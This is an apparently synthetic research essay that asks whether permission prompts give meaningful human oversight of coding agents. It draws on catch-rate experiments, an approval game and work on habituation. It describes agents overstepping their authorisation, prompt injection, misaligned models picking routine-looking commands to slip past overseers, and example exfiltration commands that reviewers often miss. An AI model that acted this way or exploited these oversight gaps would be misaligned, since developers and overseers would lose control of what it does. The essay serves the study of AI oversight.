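# Do Per-Action Permission Prompts Give Meaningful Human Oversight of Coding Agents?

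## What does a coding agent ask permission for, and what would make the answer oversight?

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out software tasks, such as fixing bugs and writing features, by editing files, running commands and using other tools in a loop. Developers often run these agents on their own computers with their own access rights, so the agent can do nearly anything the developer could do from a command line. Many agents therefore show a permission prompt before certain actions and wait until a person approves or rejects that one action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 agent products it examined as of April 2026.

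A permission prompt can give the developer control over the agent, or it can mainly record that the developer agreed, which makes the developer answerable for whatever the agent did next. The dialog looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what it contains and when it appears, and having a standard for what counts as oversight.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer types "fix the failing test, then push the change" into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Pushing sends recorded changes from the developer's machine to a shared copy of the project. The agent consists of a language model, which chooses each step, and a harness, the program that supplies the tools and carries out the model's requests. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop of gathering context, acting and verifying, in which the result of each step informs the choice of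 the next.

Before running an action, the harness checks it against stored rules. It checks deny rules first, which block the action, then ask rules, which force a prompt, and finally allow rules, which let a class of actions run without a prompt. If no rule matches, the harness follows the permission mode, a setting that determines which actions run freely, which need approval and who approves them. Anthropic points out that the harness enforces the rules and the mode regardless of what the model has written or read.

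In Manual mode, the mode with the most prompts, the model first asks to run `npm test`, the command that runs a JavaScript project's tests. The developer approves this first prompt, and the model receives the error output. It then searches the project and reads the relevant files without a prompt, because Claude Code freely allows file reads inside the project and a built-in list of read-only commands. Editing the faulty file raises a second prompt, and running the tests again raises a third. Recording the change (a "commit") and pushing it raise one each, for a total of five prompts for what may be a one-line repair. According to Wang and colleagues, a bigger request such as "refactor the authentication module" can raise dozens.

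Whether a step raises a prompt depends little on how hard it is to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo a bad edit by pressing a key twice. These copies can't reverse changes to databases, deployments and other remote systems. Yet the push, which shares the change with colleagues and may start an automatic deployment, gets the same type of dialog as the test run.

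For the test run, the dialog is titled "Bash command" (Bash is the program that interprets typed commands). It shows the description "Run the test suite", the command itself and a line stating that the command requires approval. Four options appear below that.

- "Yes" approves this one action. The developer can attach a comment, but Claude Code passes the comment to the model only after the action has run. It can steer the next step; it can't put a condition on this one.
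- "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" also saves an allow rule. The asterisk stands for any text, and the rule holds for all later sessions anywhere in that repository. For file edits the corresponding approval lasts only until the session ends.
- "Yes, and switch to auto mode" approves the command and hands most later decisions to a second model. Some prompts lack this option.
- "No" blocks the action. Without a comment, it also ends the agent's turn. With one, the model receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and carries on, possibly by another route.

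Two of the four options approve the command and remove future prompts with a single keystroke. The saved rule also covers more than it seems to, because it matches the text of a command. `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration names, so someone who saves a rule for it also approves later versions of that script.

### The same task with fewer prompts

Most Claude Code sessions no longer start in manual mode. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* still described auto mode as a research preview. By November, according to Anthropic's documentation, it was the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Auto mode relies on an automated reviewer, a separate model that approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Wang and colleagues wrote in the spring that no deployed product relied on a model alone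 to judge whether an action was safe, but the change of default has made that claim out of date.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts instead with a sandbox, a set of technical limits, enforced outside the model, on the files and network addresses an agent's commands can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can edit files and run commands inside the project folder without approval, but it must ask before using the network or writing elsewhere. The sandbox also makes the folder that holds the project's version history read-only, so Codex needs approval to commit too.

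| Step | Claude Code, Manual mode | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, default for a version-controlled project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Prompt | Automated reviewer decides | Runs in the sandbox |
| Search and read project files | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edit the faulty file | Prompt | Runs | Runs |
| Run the tests again | Prompt, unless a saved rule matches | Automated reviewer decides | Runs in the sandbox |
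| Commit | Prompt | Automated reviewer decides | Prompt |
| Push | Prompt | Automated reviewer decides, and normally allows it | Prompt |

So a developer in auto mode may see none of the five prompts, though an ask rule for `git push` restores that prompt. Codex users see the two prompts about the project's shared record, unless they route approvals to OpenAI's automated reviewer.

Bypass mode, in which the agent acts without asking, lies at the far end. The first time a developer starts an interactive session in this mode, Claude Code shows a dialog asking them to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. It stores the acceptance and skips the dialog in later sessions. That one click makes the developer explicitly responsible but gives them no control over any particular action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents,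 including Codex, and found that they tended towards two extremes: frequent prompts with a good deal of user control, or automatic review that users could neither see into nor adjust much.

### Four kinds of harm

A person answering these prompts is guarding against several different things.

An overeager action helps with the task but goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, an agent asked to push a fix might also merge it into the main version of the product, or switch off an automated check that blocked it. In an honest mistake, the agent stays within the task but does it wrong. It may run a clean-up command that deletes everything under a folder whose name is stored in a variable. If the variable is empty, the command starts deleting from the top of the file system.

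In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or a file in a downloaded package, to redirect it from the user's task. This works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and can't reliably separate them. With misalignment, the model itself pursues an aim that neither its user nor its developer intended.

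Designers have not given these four equal attention. Anthropic says its automated reviewer blocks actions that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure, or seem to have been prompted by hostile content. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, six had no stated threat, and most of the others were designed for a benign agent that could go wrong because of injection or its own errors.

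An approver needs different things to recognize each of the four kinds. A developer who remembers the original request can spot an unrequested merge from the command. Catching the empty variable requires a technical understanding of the command. With an injection, the cause may be in a file the developer never opened, and the dialog for a shell command shows the command and a short description but not the text that led to it. A misaligned model that can plan around its overseer would have reason to choose commands that look routine, so the wording of any single command is weak evidence.

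### What "meaningful" requires

Laws and guidelines often call for "meaningful" or "effective" human oversight, and mean the same by both words. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derive four conditions a person must meet to avert a risk reliably: an action that would avert it must be available to them, and they must be able to carry it out, know that it is needed, and want to take it. On their definition, oversight is effective if and only if the overseer meets all four.

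Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Permission prompts do well on this condition because the command waits for the developer's answer and the model cannot overrule a "No". But every saved rule reduces the developer's power, and a refusal covers only one command. An agent that continues after a refusal may propose something else with the same aim, and the developer then has to recognise that aim again.

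Developers have epistemic access when they have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". This knowledge doesn't have to be perfect, and how much is enough depends on the stakes. For a familiar test command, the text of the command may be enough. For a push, the developer would want to know which changes it includes, where they are going and what automation it will start, but the text `git push` doesn't include any of this.

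Self-control is the capacity to choose any available course of action and follow through, and it includes attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. They count that as ineffective oversight, even though nobody has broken a rule. The problem gets worse when a system works well for a long time, because looking elsewhere becomes rational. Psychologists call the result learned carelessness. With coding agents, the decline in attention from answering many similar prompts is usually called approval fatigue.

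Finally, having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflicts, as when a manager has to hire the best candidates and also check that the software ranking them is fair. Developers who use coding agents face such a conflict all day, because they are supposed to stop doubtful commands but also want the test fixed, and every refusal takes up their time.

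The first three conditions are also the usual conditions for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, approving a prompt doesn't by itself make the developer blameworthy. If the developer could not understand an action, or could not have kept up the attention to examine it, they didn't oversee it and aren't morally responsible for it. The law may still attach consequences to the recorded click, since legal definitions of responsibility differ from this one and from each other. *Don't blame me* (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment on how overseers see themselves. After a drone crash, participants who had had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This is evidence about how responsible people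 feel, not about whether they prevent more crashes.

The four conditions come from conceptual argument and depend heavily on the vague words "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness by arguing that different settings need different amounts of knowledge and power. This seems fair, but it means that no one can use the definition to judge whether a particular dialog is good enough for a particular developer late in the afternoon.

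### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written a similar list into law. Under *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The article goes on to name five capacities that the overseer should have, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

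- to understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
- to interpret the output correctly
- to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- to intervene, or halt the system with a stop button or something similar

Sterz and colleagues match the last two with causal power and self-control, and the first and third with epistemic access. Automation bias affects both epistemic access and self-control. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart in Article 14, since it regulates what people can do and not what they want. Article 14 also mentions the system's output but not its input, which matters for coding agents because prompt injection enters through the input.

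The clause on automation bias comes closest to addressing approval fatigue, but it is weak because it concerns awareness, and a developer who knows that people click through dialogs can still click through the next one. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the law singles out one bias and omits exhaustion, motivation and other factors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* raises a deeper objection, that the Act's focus on the companies providing AI systems does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For permission prompts, those causes would include how many dialogs appear, how alike they look and how rushed the developer is.

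Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not normally apply to coding agents. It covers only high-risk systems, which are either embedded in regulated products covered by Annex I or stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Software development is not a listed use, but Article 14 could apply if someone used the same agent for one that is, such as ranking job applicants.

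The duties also don't apply to anyone yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). White & Case's summary gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. For coding agents, the article is useful mainly as a benchmark that lawmakers have agreed on.

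### The case against relying on a human overseer

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, doubts that such lists help. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms and argued that they share two flaws: people are mostly unable to do the oversight assigned to them, and the policies legitimise flawed systems by assuming that they can. An agency can justify adopting a doubtful tool by citing a human check that doesn't work, and when the tool causes harm, the blame shifts to its operator. On this view, a poor safeguard can be worse than none, because without it somebody would have had to justify the system itself. Green wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before anyone relies on them to do so.

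Green wrote about governments, and much of the argument extends further, but it transfers imperfectly to coding agents. A defendant has no say in whether a court scores them with an algorithm, whereas many developers choose their agent, know the project well and can undo much of what goes wrong. Sterz and colleagues also caution against discarding human oversight, because the research is mixed and includes cases in which operators did catch a system's errors. But the mechanism Green describes requires only a check that people can't perform and an institution that points to it. Whether people can perform the check that permission prompts ask of them is an empirical question, and the existence of the dialog is no evidence either way.

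### Four tests for an approval

The definition and Green's objection together suggest four tests for any arrangement in which a person approves what an agent does.

1. Can the approver stop the action? The decision has to come before the effect, and a refusal has to hold.
2. Can the approver understand it? What counts is the information available at the moment of decision, including what the command will touch and whether anyone can reverse it.
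3. Can the approver attend to it? The relevant case is the fortieth prompt of a working day, answered by someone with other things to do.
4. Does the approval change outcomes? The comparison is with the same agent doing the same work without the prompt.

The fourth test replaces fitting intentions, which are hard to observe. It also answers Green's demand for evidence, and it's the easiest of the four to get wrong. Companies can readily count the approval rate, the share of all permission prompts that users approve, but a rate close to 100% is very weak evidence of poor oversight. Suppose that one request in 200 is dangerous. A developer who approves everything has an approval rate of 100%, and one who blocks every dangerous request and nothing else has a rate of 99.5%. They differ far more in their catch rate, the share of dangerous requests that a reviewer blocks, which is zero for the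 first developer and 100% for the second. Measuring the catch rate requires somebody to know already which requests were dangerous.

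## Do people catch the dangerous request?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the company took this as a sign that many users click through by reflex. The approval rate can't show that, though it may well be true.

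### What an approval rate can measure

Let p be the prevalence of danger, meaning the share of prompts that ask for something dangerous. Let h be the catch rate, and let f be the false-rejection rate, the share of harmless requests that the user rejects. Users then reject p·h of all prompts because they caught a danger, and (1 − p)·f although the request was harmless. So:

approval rate = 1 − [p·h + (1 − p)·f]

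The value of p in everyday coding is uncertain, but suppose that one prompt in a thousand is dangerous (p = 0.1%) and that f is 3%. A reviewer who catches every dangerous request then approves 96.90% of prompts, one who catches 13.6% of them approves 96.99%, and one who catches none approves 97.00%. All three rates round to 97% because dangerous requests are so rare that the approval rate depends almost entirely on f.

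Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Under the same assumptions, only about 3% of the perfect reviewer's rejections would block something dangerous. The rest would come from developers who wanted a different approach, had changed their minds or had misjudged a safe command.

Users catch a dangerous prompt only by rejecting it, so h can't exceed the rejection rate divided by p. If one prompt in ten were dangerous, a 97% approval rate would mean that users missed at least 70% of the dangerous ones. If one in a thousand were dangerous, the same approval rate would be consistent with users catching all of them or none.

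The rise from 93% to 97% is ambiguous for the same reason. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer steps they disliked. The mix of prompts may also have changed, because each saved allow rule removes some prompts from the count.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do push back on some dialogs. But even people who read every dialog carefully would reject more plans than permission prompts, because a plan leaves much to disagree about besides safety, whereas a request to run the tests usually has one sensible answer. Measuring h requires planting requests known to be dangerous and counting how many of them users catch.

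### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested this through a research firm, which recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text differed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with its automated reviewer's decisions on the same commands.

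The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). The 95% confidence interval for the testers' rate is roughly 11.5% to 15.7%, so chance matters little. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

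| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command ran only when both the person and the reviewer allowed it, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The reviewer alone would have stopped 89.0%, so adding the person raises the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points.

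The gain is small partly because the testers blocked only 5% of the commands the reviewer missed, compared with 15% of the commands it also blocked. If the testers' and the reviewer's errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Some commands probably looked more innocent than others to both the testers and the model.

The 0.6-point figure comes from people who answered every prompt, with nobody screening the prompts first. Someone who receives a handful of escalated requests a day may read them differently.

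Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. The lower figure is probably more relevant to a working day, because Anthropic puts the number of these decisions at dozens or hundreds a day. It is also close to the rate expected from someone who doesn't read the prompts. Such a person would reject dangerous and harmless commands equally often (h = f), and real users reject about 3% of all prompts. This comparison is only suggestive, because the 5% and the 3% come from different groups of people.

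Even testers who had seen few prompts, and had had little time to tire of them, caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands, so most of the failure was present from the start of the session.

### How much weight the result can bear

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. It published the experiment in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default, and a low human catch rate was the best argument for that change. Anthropic calls the commands "clearly dangerous" but doesn't list them, so outsiders can't check whether an experienced developer would agree. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post with the same title as Anthropic's, accepted that automated review is better than constant confirmation. But he noted that the automated reviewer would still have let 11% of the commands through. He asked for more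 independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, and the human catch rate should be independently confirmed too.

Anthropic conceded in its earlier article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who manually approves every action with care, which is some reason not to dismiss the result as marketing. The concession is compatible with the result, because the experiment suggests that few of the testers were reviewing actions carefully.

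The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, since the credentials weren't theirs and no colleague would have lost any work. A developer who could wipe out a week of their own changes has a stronger reason to read the command, and knows the project well enough to notice when something doesn't belong. These differences suggest that 13.6% underestimates how often developers would catch a dangerous request in their own projects.

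Other features of the design push the estimate up. People who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care. The planted command was also unrelated to the work in progress, so it should have stood out more than a real overeager action, which grows out of the task and looks like a reasonable next step. I would not trust anyone's guess about which of these effects is larger.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 13.6% catch rate fits two very different populations. About one tester in seven might read every prompt and catch nearly every dangerous command, or every tester might read about one prompt in seven. An employer could pick out good reviewers in the first case but not in the second. Only repeated tests of the same person can distinguish the two.

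Second, the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people early and late. If people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, they will be over-represented in the late results and account for some of the decline. Putting the planted command at a random position would reduce this problem, but Anthropic says only that it came partway through.

Finally, Anthropic reported no false-rejection rate for the testers. A catch rate means little without one, since anybody can catch everything by rejecting everything.

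### A game in which a third of the commands were threats

A browser game reversed several of these conditions. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands in a terminal styled after Claude Code, with a time limit of 60 seconds according to Dr. Web's *Permission Fatigue*. The game's maker published the results in Scale X's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, which covers 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs, or about ten per run. Roughly 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew they were supposed to spot them.

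The average player caught about 66% of threats, nearly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers. Catch rates varied greatly by type of command.

| Type of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | `rm -rf /`, which deletes everything on the machine | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the machine | Planting a scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | Installing a package with a deliberately misspelt name | 33.4% |
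| Reaching beyond the task | `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which prints cloud access keys | 35.0% |

Players missed credential theft about three times as often as outright destruction. They most often missed `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of players approved. Like `npm test`, it runs whatever script the project's configuration names. The game's history log, just above the prompt, showed that this script sent data to an outside address. Scale X included three commands of this kind, and players missed them 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other attacks that sent data out or ran foreign code.

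Because of this spread, any single catch rate, including Anthropic's, depends on which requests the test contains. The same developer would have very different catch rates on a test full of `rm -rf /` and a test full of project scripts.

Scale X also recorded how often people blocked harmless commands, which Anthropic's experiment left out. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which clears old build output, 45% of the time. They blocked a command that frees a network port 43% of the time, and one that points the package installer at an internal server 59% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat (usually three or four, since the game was short), but only 21% of players did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved everything. Some of the high catch rate therefore came from general suspicion, and blocking that many safe commands would disrupt real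 work.

Some of the labels are also debatable. Players split almost evenly over `cat ~/.zshrc`, which prints a shell settings file. The command exposes a developer's access keys if they are stored in that file, and is otherwise harmless. Scale X acknowledges this ambiguity, along with the artificial time pressure and the unrealistic number of threats. The players also chose to play a game about catching rogue agents, so they were not a typical group.

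### Rarity and expectation

The game and the experiment differ in too many ways to compare 66% with 13.6% directly. But other research links two of these differences to missed dangers. Threats were common in the game but rare in the experiment, and only the players expected them.

A smaller study fits the same pattern. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant, and seven of the 18 actions overreached. Participants who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and did better than those who set standing rules.

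Psychologists have studied how rarity affects detection mainly through visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray image or a letter among similar letters. As targets become rarer, people miss a larger share of them, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes in people's searching when targets are rare.

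When targets became rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one. This shift in their criterion had a standardised effect of 1.80, with a 95% interval from 1.46 to 2.14. Their sensitivity, which is how well they could tell targets from everything else, showed no reliable change.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for permission prompts. Suppose that each command gives the reader some impression of danger, that these impressions follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for safe commands and one for dangerous ones, and that the reader rejects any command above a threshold. The distance between the curves, measured in standard deviations, is then

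d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Take a game player who catches 66% of threats and, as an assumption, blocks 20% of safe commands. This gives a d′ of about 1.25. Now let the same person raise the threshold until they reject only 3% of safe commands, as Claude Code users do. With no loss of ability, their catch rate falls to a little over a quarter.

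So a change of threshold could explain much, but not all, of the gap between the game and the experiment. The model applies only if people read the command, and some of the testers may not have. Few of the pooled visual search studies tested prevalence below 1%, though dangerous requests are probably that rare among permission prompts. The smaller studies also reported larger effects, so the average may be inflated. Recognising a letter is also not much like working out what a shell command will do.

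Rarity alone probably doesn't explain why people miss attacks, because they also miss frequent attacks that they aren't expecting. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people three ordinary tasks each with an AI agent that the researchers had compromised. Every task contained an attack, but participants weren't told that the study concerned security. With only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual. An alert that interrupted the work when the output looked suspicious raised this to 25%. Technical professionals did no better than others. The participants were judging an agent's output rather than approving commands, and the paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the exact differences are uncertain.

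People can also let defects through when they review an agent's code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the visible checks did not reveal. In the first round, they fixed 10 of 36 such defects (27.8%). The researchers then showed them how their solutions had actually performed, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%), though practice may account for part of the improvement. Skill also seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but these groups had only seven and six members.

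In 79% of the tasks where a hidden defect went unfixed, participants rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at four or five out of five. A developer's confidence in the result is therefore poor evidence that they checked it properly.

Feedback helped participants in this study, but Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made the low-prevalence effect worse. Both results make sense if feedback teaches people how common the problem is. In the programming study, participants learned from feedback that defects were frequent and that they had been missing them. In a search for rare targets, feedback mostly confirms that there is nothing to find. Everyday use of a coding agent resembles the search for rare targets, because the developer approves an action, nothing bad happens, and the next prompt seems a little safer.

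Better agents could therefore make their overseers worse at catching dangerous requests. If a new model proposes half as many dangerous actions, p falls, and people become more likely to miss the ones that remain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls the general pattern the irony of automation, meaning that people find it harder to intervene reliably as the system becomes more capable. The number of dangerous approvals may still fall, because it depends on p·(1 − h), and halving p outweighs any drop in h if h was already below 50%.

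Expectation may also reconcile the 13.6% catch rate with Anthropic's recommendation that users still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Someone who has singled out a few actions as risky looks for trouble when they appear, and nobody in the experiment was in that position.

### Testing developers on their own projects

The best available evidence from real work is indirect. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

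This confirms that dangerous actions get past even people who have something at stake. It can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because it doesn't count the dangerous requests that users refused. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the permission mode, since users chose their own modes and may have done so to suit different kinds of work.

Airports already run the kind of test that would fill this gap. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. Screeners learn immediately when they have found one, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard must attend further training. A coding agent's harness could similarly show developers an occasional dangerous command that it would not run even if they approved it.

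A trial of this kind looks feasible. If the true catch rate is about 14%, some 185 planted commands would measure it to within five percentage points. If each developer answers 50 prompts a day and one prompt in a thousand is a plant, each would see one plant every 20 working days, so 185 developers could produce the estimate in about a month. A year-long trial would give roughly a dozen results per developer, enough to start telling careful reviewers from lucky ones.

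The choice of planted requests would matter as much as their number. Developers on their own projects know which branch is shared, which database is live and what they asked the agent to do. This knowledge is most useful for catching overeager actions, which look harmless to someone who doesn't know the project. A person who misses a disguised script might reliably stop a push to the wrong branch, and neither the experiment nor the game could have shown this. The trial would also need to record refusals of harmless commands, because a person who refused everything would catch every planted request.

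But planting commands would change how developers behave. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a rare letter, and mixing in extra trials with a known target improved detection of the real ones. Further experiments suggested that the extra trials worked by making targets seem more common, and that they mostly helped people find targets resembling the planted ones. Researchers who want to know how developers behave today would therefore have to plant commands very rarely and withhold feedback until the end. An employer who mainly wants better oversight could plant them often and give feedback right away, but fake deletions probably wouldn't help developers much in noticing a leaked key.

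## Why do developers approve without close reading, and what do they check instead?

Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start of a session, so fatigue can't fully explain why people approve requests they haven't read. Repetition does dull attention, but developers also skim prompts because the requests are nearly always harmless, reading them takes time, and other work is waiting. Many carefully review plans and finished code instead, which protects them against some harms much better than others.

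### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they meet repeatedly, without any decision to pay less attention. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, showed 22 people in a brain scanner 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screenshots, six times each in random order. With repetition, activity fell steadily in visual areas and several frontal ones, and rose in two areas of a network associated with mind wandering. Some regions, including one linked to anticipating unpleasant events, responded more strongly to warnings than to screenshots, but their response to warnings faded about as fast as their response to screenshots.

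The participants only had to indicate whether each image was common in their experience, so the scans are weak evidence about decisions. Behavioural studies show a similar pattern, however. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of the field, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Much of that drop is harmless, because nobody needs 15 seconds for a text they already know. But in a permission prompt, the layout stays the same while the command changes. A developer who recognises the dialog may feel that they know what it contains when they have only seen its layout before.

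Android phones had a similar problem. Just before installing an app, Android used to list everything the app could access, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 users, of whom 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched 24 people install one. Four looked at the list. Ten knew about it but didn't look, and three of them volunteered that they used to. The other ten had never noticed it. These lists appeared for about 90% of apps, and one woman had gradually stopped worrying about location access because so many of her apps requested it.

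In the laboratory, 22 of 25 participants read other users' reviews before installing, and some had learned from reviews whether an app's permissions were reasonable. Reading the permission list might not have helped them much, since only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what permissions meant.

### How often a warning is right

Habituation doesn't make every warning useless. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data from two browsers to record how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

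| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be an imitation that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The warnings about malicious and imitation sites were almost always correct, and Akhawe and Felt treated the false alarms as negligible. Identity warnings often appear because a server is set up badly, which the browser usually can't tell from an attack. People heeded the warnings about malicious and imitation sites far more often than the identity warnings.

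Repetition may also have contributed to the 37-point gap between the browsers. Firefox could remember an exception for a site, whereas Chrome showed the identity warning again on every visit. But Chrome also gave users no way past the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, so the sites left in its count were less sensitive. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this exclusion could explain up to 15 points of the gap.

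Technical skill did not clearly make people more likely to heed browser warnings. Firefox users on Linux, which is popular with technical people, clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows. The pattern did not hold for every type of warning, and Akhawe and Felt inferred skill from people's choice of software.

A permission prompt is a poorer signal of danger than any of these warnings. A browser shows a warning because it has detected a sign of trouble, while Claude Code's manual mode prompts because the action belongs to a broad class, such as shell commands that can change something, so a developer who assumes the next request is harmless will nearly always be right.

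### What careful reading costs

Suppose that reading a prompt properly takes 15 seconds and glancing at it takes 2, as with the repeated messages above, and that one prompt in a thousand is dangerous. Careful reading then takes about 3.6 extra hours per dangerous request, and the reader may still misjudge that request. The extra time is clearly worthwhile if the request would wipe a customer database and clearly excessive if it would delete a folder that the agent can rebuild in a minute. The developer has to decide how carefully to read before knowing which kind of request it is.

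The estimate leaves out the time and effort lost to interruptions. The agent waits until somebody answers, so a developer who has turned to other work must come back, remember the task and judge the command. Prompts can also frustrate developers who stay at the screen. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one said that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of being faster.

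Deadlines make the trade-off harsher. Another interviewee described having three hours to deliver a piece of work and said, "I'm not going to read anything." This developer would let the agent generate the code, check only the result by testing it, and ship it if it worked.

Running several agents at once adds to the load. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers said that a well-structured plan let them leave an agent running and gave them "free time to manage other agents". A prompt may then come from a task the developer hasn't thought about for half an hour. Some agents also start helper agents, and one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that a user can't really perceive what those are doing.

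In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. 58% found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. Half admitted that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents alongside other tasks, or to handle approval requests and other interruptions, tended to agree more strongly that they did this. Both correlations were weak (0.24 and 0.22), and they don't establish which came first.

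### What developers say they do with prompts

Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Some looked mainly at one part of the request, such as the file it named (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests again and again.

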